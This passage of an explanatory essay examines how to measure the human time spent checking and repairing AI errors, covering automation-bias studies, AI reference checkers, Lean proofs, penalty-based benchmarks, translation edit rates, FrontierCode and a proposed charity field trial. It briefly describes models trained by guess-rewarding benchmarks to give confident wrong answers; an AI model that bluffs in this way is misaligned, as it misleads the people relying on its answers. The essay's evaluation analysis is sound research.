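In studies of people, researchers more often examine whether participants notice a machine's errors at all. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it.

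In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they did not. The physicians saw the outcome after each decision, so they could have discovered that the drug worked equally well in both groups.

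They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, 118 physicians used a drug that did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. They rated it at 67.6 and 47.2, when both ratings should have been zero.

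Following the label also kept the physicians from learning that it was wrong. Someone who treats 27 of 30 patients sees only three untreated ones, too few to judge the drug's effect. The same thing can happen in practice if doctors nearly always do what an AI recommends.

The experiments had no group that saw the labels without any mention of AI, so they don't show whether attributing the labels to AI gave them special influence. Physicians may trust any official-looking classification, and that may even be sensible when the disease is unknown and there is no patient history. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the physicians misjudged the drug as well as prescribing it wrongly.

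Clinicians resist some bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, 13 of which reported results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. Wrong advice often made clinicians' diagnoses worse, but where studies measured agreement, clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice. Experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more persuasive, but in two others they lowered clinicians' trust in an AI that was wrong. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

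### Tone, disclaimers and useful warnings

Tentative wording may do little to help people spot a chatbot's errors. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey on chatbot health advice, participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it had phrased its advice tentatively. Disclaimers had inconsistent effects on whether people would seek a second opinion.

The survey was exploratory. Everyone read the same conversations, and the researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so a difference between two conversations could have several causes. Still, a disclaimer that appears with both right and wrong answers cannot help anyone tell them apart.

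Zhu and colleagues got a similar result when they rewrote models' justifications. Making only the least confident answers sound uncertain worked no better than making all of them sound uncertain, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were wrong. Numbered steps, simpler wording and a more professional style did not reliably help either, and all three made errors harder to catch on GSM8K.

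New information did help. For maths, the researchers had a model compare an answer with several alternative answers to the same question, then rewrite the justification to point out where the answers disagreed. This raised the overall score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and added a note beside the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. These gains are modest, and in the factual test another AI did most of the checking instead of the reader.

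### What an AI checker hands back

AI checkers have some of the same weaknesses as people. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 model readily rejected clearly wrong answers to trivia questions but had more trouble with plausible wrong ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), missing steps were the hardest flaw for both people and AI models to notice because, unlike contradictions or invented facts, they don't appear in the text.

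Even a checker that catches most errors can create a lot of work if it also raises false alarms. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested how well AI models recognise false references in scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. That sounds respectable until one allows for how rare false references are. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share. For 1,000 references, of which 20 are false, their results imply:

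| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Flags to check per false reference caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 39 |
| Two-stage system | 20 | 36 | 3 |

If a person needs five minutes to check each reference Opus flags, checking them all takes about 14 hours, most of it spent on references that were fine. Checking all 1,000 references by hand would take 83 hours. Using Opus therefore saves about 69 hours, and it misses only about two false references.

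The amount of checking also barely falls as authors' tools improve. If only two references in 1,000 were false, Opus would still flag about 154 real ones, and a person would have to check about 86 flags for each false reference it caught.

Authors may have to do some of this work. With a 15% false-positive rate, an author who cites 40 real papers can expect about six flags. Kim and colleagues note that each flag accuses a named person. They also note that the machine-learning conference ICLR reported a significant false-positive rate when it screened papers in 2026.

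The two-stage system does much better because an ordinary program first looks up each reference in databases, and an AI examines only the uncertain ones. Its results probably overstate how well it works, since the researchers developed the program alongside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse when it was simply given access to the databases, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms, and any model's rates depend heavily on how its instructions are worded.

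Several different checkers could together catch more errors than one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when three leading models judged AI agents' work, their mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. This is some evidence against Catalini and colleagues' assumption that AI checkers largely share the blind spots of the systems they check. But a person who follows up every flag from three checkers also has to deal with the false alarms from all three.

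### When a computer can check every step

In mathematics, formal proofs can avoid these false alarms. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The computer applies fixed rules regardless of how convincing an argument sounds, so a plausible mistake fails the check just as an obvious one does.

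On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled, two programs confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

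In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports that his own machine checks of all 175,187 files finished without errors within a day of the release. Nobody had to understand the argument to run these checks. His draft explanation for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

Such a check can fail in two ways. One is a bug in the checking program. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led him to write a checker with a formal proof of its reliability. His checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

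The computer may also have checked the wrong statement. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's estimate that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the attached Lean files could easily have assumed so. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

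Formal proofs used to take too much effort for most work. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose engineers spent about ten times as long proving that it worked as they had spent designing and building it. AI can now write much of the proof. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to check a paper. Most of the work of checking then falls to the author, who chose to use AI, and every later reader can repeat the check with little effort.

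### Which tasks have cheap checks

Few tasks come with a precise statement of what a right answer would be, so a computer can usually settle only part of the question:

| Task | What a computer can settle | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Software | Whether the code passes its tests or meets a formal specification | Whether the tests or specification cover what users need |
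| Citations | Usually, whether the source exists | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Accounts | Whether the figures match the records and add up | Whether the assumptions are reasonable |
| Medical advice | Whether it quotes a test result correctly | Whether the diagnosis fits and what it has overlooked |

If better models make more convincing errors, that matters little for tasks near the top of the table, because most of the check doesn't depend on how the answer reads. Tasks near the bottom rely mostly on human judgment, and a fluent explanation can mislead the person checking. Joe Riley's cancer report belonged near the bottom, since its citations were real and the problem was how it interpreted them.

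To find out whether people face the same problem as AI checkers, researchers could show readers wrong answers that an older and a newer model gave to the same questions. The readers should include specialists and ordinary users, and most of the answers they see should be right, as in everyday use. If readers caught 60% of the older model's errors and 50% of the newer one's, about 400 verdicts on each model's wrong answers would be enough to detect the difference, though researchers would need more if each reader gave many of the verdicts.

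The researchers should also time each check and count the errors that readers accept per 100 answers. If readers catch a smaller share of the newer model's errors on the same questions, its errors are harder to spot. The newer model could still be safer to use if its error rate has fallen by a larger factor than readers' chance of missing an error has risen. Otherwise, people who rely on it would have at least as many undetected errors as before, despite its better accuracy score.

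## How evaluations could measure the cost of correction

In the formula so far, the cost of an AI answer depends on the error rate (e), the time people spend checking (c), the share of errors they catch (d), the time a repair takes (r), the loss from a missed error (h) and the share of that loss that remains after a correction (q). An accuracy score measures only e. Evaluators can measure the others in several ways, from a small change in how they mark a test to a trial that records the time spent by everyone an answer affects.

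### Marking wrong answers below blank ones

The easiest change is to take points off for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary marking encourages plausible errors. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a randomly guessed day of the year has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests therefore also train it to guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know"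 may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses k points, while a right one still earns one point and abstaining earns none. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)k points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives:

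k = t/(1 − t)

If the confidence threshold t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it does better to abstain and score zero. Ordinary marking is the case where t is zero and wrong answers carry no penalty.

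Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the penalty, because a few extra hallucination tests will not outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Their mathematics is hard to dispute, but their account of why models hallucinate is less certain, because they did not train the same model under both marking rules and compare the results.

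### What a penalty does to the rankings

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a knowledge test that penalizes wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell to 51% on this benchmark. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas including health, law and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and abstaining earns nothing, and the net score ranges from −100 to 100. When the first results came out in 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did poorly despite strong results on general tests. The older Llama 3.1 405B did well.

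In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy or that it had made public. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports net scores on the new version of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Opus must have answered about 65% correctly, given its net score and its hallucination rate of 50%. Opus was therefore more accurate, but Carbon had the higher net score because errors lose points. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead on both measures, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

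A one-point penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Few doctors would want a chatbot to name a diagnosis whenever it was 51% sure. The table shows what the same answers would score under heavier penalties. Gemini 4 Argon is an earlier version of Carbon.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
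| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.5% | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 30 |

With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, Fable and the two Gemini models score too close together to rank. With a penalty of nine, the least accurate of the four models comes first. The nine-point penalty is a little unfair to the Claude models, which weren't told about it and might have abstained more often if they had been. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions for this reason.

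Artificial Analysis also includes this test in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, a model can lose points by giving one more right answer. Suppose Fable correctly answered one more question in every hundred that it had previously declined. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but the number of questions it did not get right would fall from 21 to 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. In the overall ranking, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination. A plain penalty avoids this because it scores each answer separately.

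Established tests show some signs of changing in the way Kalai and colleagues hoped. One of their ten benchmarks was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. For one of its smaller indexes, Artificial Analysis now runs the exam's multiple-choice questions with an option to decline.

### Why one penalty cannot suit everyone

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on whose time a mistake would take. Suppose a user who gets no answer from the AI needs 25 minutes to find one elsewhere. When the AI does answer, assume the figures for Model B in the earlier example, where checking takes five minutes and catches four errors in five, and a repair takes 20 minutes. A right answer then saves 20 minutes. If a missed error takes 120 minutes of somebody's time, a wrong answer leads to an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 40 minutes of repairs and later trouble.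 With the five minutes of checking, that makes 45 minutes, or 20 more than if the AI had not answered. The AI should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

Other circumstances lead to very different thresholds:

| Does the user check? | Time lost to a missed error | Whose time counts | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 120 minutes | Everyone's | 50% |
| Yes | 480 minutes | Everyone's | 82% |
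| No | 480 minutes | Everyone's | 95% |
| No | 480 minutes | Only the user's, who bears none of the loss | 0% |

The bottom two rows describe the same event, in which a user forwards an answer without reading it. The user saves 25 minutes whether the answer is right or wrong, so they would prefer a model that never abstains. The person who receives the answer needs a model that abstains unless it is 95% sure. If the user is the paying customer, a developer has a commercial reason to build the model that never abstains, as in the bottom row.

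Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm differs between problems, applications and groups of users. A benchmark could avoid much of this problem by running its questions at several stated confidence thresholds and publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers at each. A hospital could then consult the results at 95%, and someone drafting party invitations could consult those at 50%.

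Even so, a penalty weights all errors equally, as an accuracy score does. It represents c, d, r and h, but the evaluator has to get their values from another source.

### Counting the edits

Machine translation researchers have measured the work of correcting errors for about two decades. In 2006 Matthew Snover and colleagues proposed human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. An editor makes as few changes as possible to turn the machine's translation into a fluent one with the right meaning. HTER is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected version. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a phrase.

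Suppose a machine translates a line from a medicine leaflet as "Take daily one tablet with the food", and the correct version is "Take one tablet weekly with food". The editor moves "daily" to a more natural place, changes it to "weekly" and deletes "the". That is three edits for a six-word sentence, so HTER is 0.5. HTER counts the three edits equally, even though changing "daily" to "weekly" stops the patient from taking seven times the intended dose and the other two only tidy up the English.

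Counting edits can give a misleading idea of how long correction takes. Suppose one 500-word leaflet has 50 clumsy words, and another reads perfectly but has "daily" where it should have "weekly". If the editor needs 20 minutes to compare either leaflet with the original, plus six seconds for each edit, the first leaflet takes 25 minutes and the second takes just over 20, even though the first needs 50 times as many edits.

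| | Edits | HTER | Editor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy leaflet | 50 | 0.10 | 25 minutes |
| Fluent leaflet with the wrong dose | 1 | 0.002 | 20 minutes |

The fluent leaflet scores 50 times better on HTER, but it saves the editor only a fifth of the time, because nearly all the work was in looking for the error. An editor who skips the comparison and just reads for style would find nothing to change in the fluent leaflet, so its HTER would be zero, a perfect score, and patients would receive the wrong dose. Any measure based on the repairs people actually make gives a model a better score when nobody notices its errors.

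In *Repairing Texts* (2001), Hans Krings distinguished the time an editor takes to correct a translation, the technical effort of typing and moving text, and the cognitive effort of recognising a problem and deciding what to do about it. HTER roughly measures only the technical effort. Software that records keystrokes can also record the time, and a long pause before a small edit is a rough sign of cognitive effort, although the editor may have been taking a break.

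An office could use the same methods on reports, emails or spreadsheets by comparing the AI's draft with the final version sent and recording how long the file was open. This would be much better than asking staff to remember how long they spent on workslop. The comparison would also count changes made purely for taste, so the office would need a baseline of how much staff edit colleagues' drafts. These methods would still miss the time a recipient later spends arguing about the document or acting on a mistake in it.

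### Would the maintainer accept it?

In software, the person who would have to repair a faulty change already decides whether to accept it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on that decision. It tests whether the maintainers of a real open-source project would merge an AI agent's work, meaning add it to the official code. The maintainers write the marking criteria, which include whether the code does what it should, whether it breaks anything that used to work and whether it follows the project's conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

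Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark, with larger changes to make and more criteria to meet. Each solution gets a weighted score, but it scores zero if it fails any criterion that would stop a maintainer from merging it. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Some models fell much further. SWE-2 dropped from third place with 50.0% on the old version to sixth with 23.9% on the new one.

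The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers requirements that a good engineer would work out without being told. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a similar part. An agent that fixes only the reported bug has produced a plausible error, because it did exactly what the user asked and the user may not look where the other bug remains.

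This makes FrontierCode a better guide to a maintainer's workload than a test that only runs the code, but it still doesn't measure how much work a rejected change causes. If one agent forgets a check that the maintainer can add in five minutes, and another builds its whole solution on the wrong design, both get zero. The benchmark also doesn't measure the work of finding problems. Its tests and AI judge apply criteria that a panel of maintainers chose in advance, while a maintainer who receives an unfamiliar change has no list of what to look for.

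The AI failure rate also doesn't show how much correction human work would have needed. Cognition reports that its reference solution differs from the change the project accepted in 80% of the tasks, partly because human and automated reviews often found subtle flaws in the original. An AI agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in one project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after people reviewed the finding. Some human-written code that projects merged would presumably lose marks under these criteria too, so the AI failure rate is a gross figure, with no human failure rate subtracted.

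Measuring repair time would take little work compared with building the benchmark. The developers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 132 tasks, or at least 5,280 hours in total. Artificial Analysis runs each model three times on each task, producing 396 changes per model. If maintainers needed half an hour on average to bring each change up to standard, the repairs would take about 200 hours per model. A random quarter of the changes would take about 50 hours and would probably be enough for a useful average. The maintainers should start without seeing the criteria, so that the time includes finding the problems.

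### Rating how hard an answer is to check

When timing people is too expensive, evaluators can ask for an estimate of the checking effort. VEX-Bench, Huang and colleagues' benchmark of false news articles, includes a scale for this from 1 to 5. An article gets a 1 if a reader could debunk it within a minute and a 5 if it makes several claims that need an expert, some of which may be impossible to verify. The ratings in between cover longer searches and more specialised knowledge.

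To test whether people apply the scale consistently, the researchers had two annotators independently rate 100 articles from the text alone, with no way to look anything up. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. By convention, 0.8 counts as reliable and 0.667 as good enough for tentative conclusions. An AI judge that the researchers had tuned to match the annotators reached at least 0.667 agreement with them on every scale in the benchmark. Two other AI judges, given the same instructions but not tuned, agreed somewhat less.

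Agreement doesn't guarantee that the ratings are right, since two people who have never checked a claim about bank regulation can easily agree that it would take ten minutes and both be wrong. A fact-checking AI agent more often failed to find enough evidence about articles with higher ratings, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody timed a person checking those articles.

Averaging the ratings can also mislead, because they don't rise in proportion to checking time. Suppose checks at the five levels take 1, 5, 20, 60 and 240 minutes. If every answer from one model gets a 3, checking takes 20 minutes on average. If half of another model's answers get a 1 and half get a 5, the average rating is also 3, but checking takes about two hours on average. An evaluator could avoid this by timing people on a few dozen items at each level and converting the ratings into minutes before averaging.

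Checking an article cost more than writing it, and how much more depended mostly on the price of the model that wrote it. Checking cost 15 to 22 cents per article, whichever of the seven models wrote it. Writing one cost 4.3 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive model, and 0.13 cents with Grok 4.1 Fast. Checking therefore cost 3.6 times as much as writing for Gemini and 169 times as much for Grok, although checking Grok's articles cost only about 40% more than checking Gemini's. Across all the articles, checking cost 12.4 times as much as writing.

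All of these checking costs are for an AI agent, not a person. The average of 18 cents would pay someone earning $30 an hour for about 22 seconds. The ratio therefore can't be used to estimate how much human time an AI error takes, and a benchmark meant to track c should report the cost of checking separately.

A rating of this kind estimates how long a check would take, while error verifiability measures how well a reader can tell right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator needs both, because an answer that takes 20 minutes to check is much less of a problem if the check nearly always finds the error.

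### Timing everyone the answer reaches

Benchmarks like these can measure checking and repair, but the people harmed by a missed error are usually not part of the benchmark. Even GDPval, which includes the time an expert needs to review an AI's work, measures nothing after the expert accepts it. Finding out what happens next requires a field trial that tracks how real answers affect the people who receive them.

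A charity that gives written advice to tenants would be a good place to measure the time people spend correcting AI errors. A tenant asks whether the landlord can raise the rent, and an adviser writes a reply. The tenant may show it to the landlord, who may ask a letting agent or a solicitor whether it is right. If the reply gives the wrong notice period in confident legal language, several people who have never used the charity's AI tool may spend time checking it.

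The researchers would randomly assign each incoming question to an adviser working with or without the tool. They would use the questions answered without it to measure how much correction ordinary human advice needs. Randomising by question avoids a problem in METR's trials, where developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Advisers cannot do that, because the questions come from tenants. Urgent cases, such as an eviction within days, should stay out of the trial.

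Each question would have a case number, and everyone would record their time against it:

- Advisers and their supervisors log the minutes they spend drafting, checking and repairing each reply.
- Researchers phone the tenant after two weeks and again after six months to ask how much time the problem has taken, what the tenant did about it and who else became involved.
- They then contact those people, pay them for the interview and ask the same questions, including whether anyone else helped.
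- At the end, housing lawyers who don't know which replies involved AI check a random fifth of them for errors that nobody noticed.

The third step would find outside experts like David Bond. The audit in the last step avoids the weakness of HTER, where an unnoticed error improves the score. When the auditors find a mistake, the charity has to tell the tenant, which is another reason to exclude cases where a six-month delay could do serious harm.

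The main result would be the average time per question, divided by who spent it. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Minutes per question | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 60 | 35 | −25 |
| Supervisor | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Tenant | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Landlords, agents, council staff and outside lawyers | 5 | 15 | +10 |
| Total | 80 | 72 | −8 |

The charity's own records would show a saving of 22 minutes per question. The trial would show that people outside the charity spend an extra 14 minutes per question, which leaves a net saving of eight. The researchers should also report the losses in money, since an hour of a solicitor's time costs more than an hour of most people's, and a tenant who wrongly pays a rent increase loses money as well as time.

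If the total time per question has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the trial would need about 900 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight minutes. Some people won't answer the phone, and those annoyed by a bad reply may be more willing to talk. The researchers could check for this by comparing response rates in the two groups and trying harder to reach a random sample of those who didn't respond.

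Both groups have the same number of questions, so this design would not show whether AI leads people to send more documents. Measuring that would require randomising whole teams. The design would also probably miss rare disasters. If one AI reply in a thousand led to a court case that took up 500 hours, this would add an average of 30 minutes of work per reply, but there would be a 41% chance that no such case occurred among 900 AI replies. To measure such cases, evaluators need records that cover far more replies than any trial could, such as court decisions, insurance claims and complaints to regulators.

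### Expense, delay and differences between settings

A trial like this needs staff, interviews and lawyers, whereas a benchmark can test a new model in an afternoon. The interviews would take 600 hours if a researcher spent 20 minutes on each of 1,800 questions. If a lawyer needed an hour for each of the 360 replies in the audit, the total would be about 1,000 hours, before setup and analysis. This is a lot for a charity, but less than a fifth of the time that developers spent writing the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0. The PreA trial in China collected timings from more than 2,000 patients in busy hospitals, so this can be done without stopping work.

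Delay is a more serious problem. METR's finding that AI slowed developers down was out of date within about a year, and a six-month trial will often end after most users have replaced the model it tested. One solution is to keep the trial running and change the model. Medical researchers do this in platform trials, which add new treatments and drop old ones while still recruiting patients to a comparison group. The charity could keep answering one question in ten without AI and switch the others to each new model as it arrives.

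Some of the results would also apply to later models. A tenant who has acted on the wrong notice period needs about the same help whichever system made the mistake, so r, q and h should change slowly for a given type of error. Evaluators could measure them every few years and combine them with a new model's error rate from a cheap test. They would have to be more careful with c and d, because old figures for checking will be too optimistic if newer models make errors that are harder to spot. In that case, evaluators will need to time a new sample of checks for each generation of models.

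The cost of a model's errors varies between settings, which is a reason to publish its components separately, along with who bears each, instead of a single figure. Ten minutes of extra checking matters more in an emergency department than in a tenants' advice charity, and a missed error can do far more damage in the emergency department. A legal advice service that wanted to use the charity's results could keep the measured times for checking a letter and explaining a mistake to a client, but replace the loss from a missed error with its own estimate. It could also time 50 of its own cases to see whether the charity's times were close to its own.
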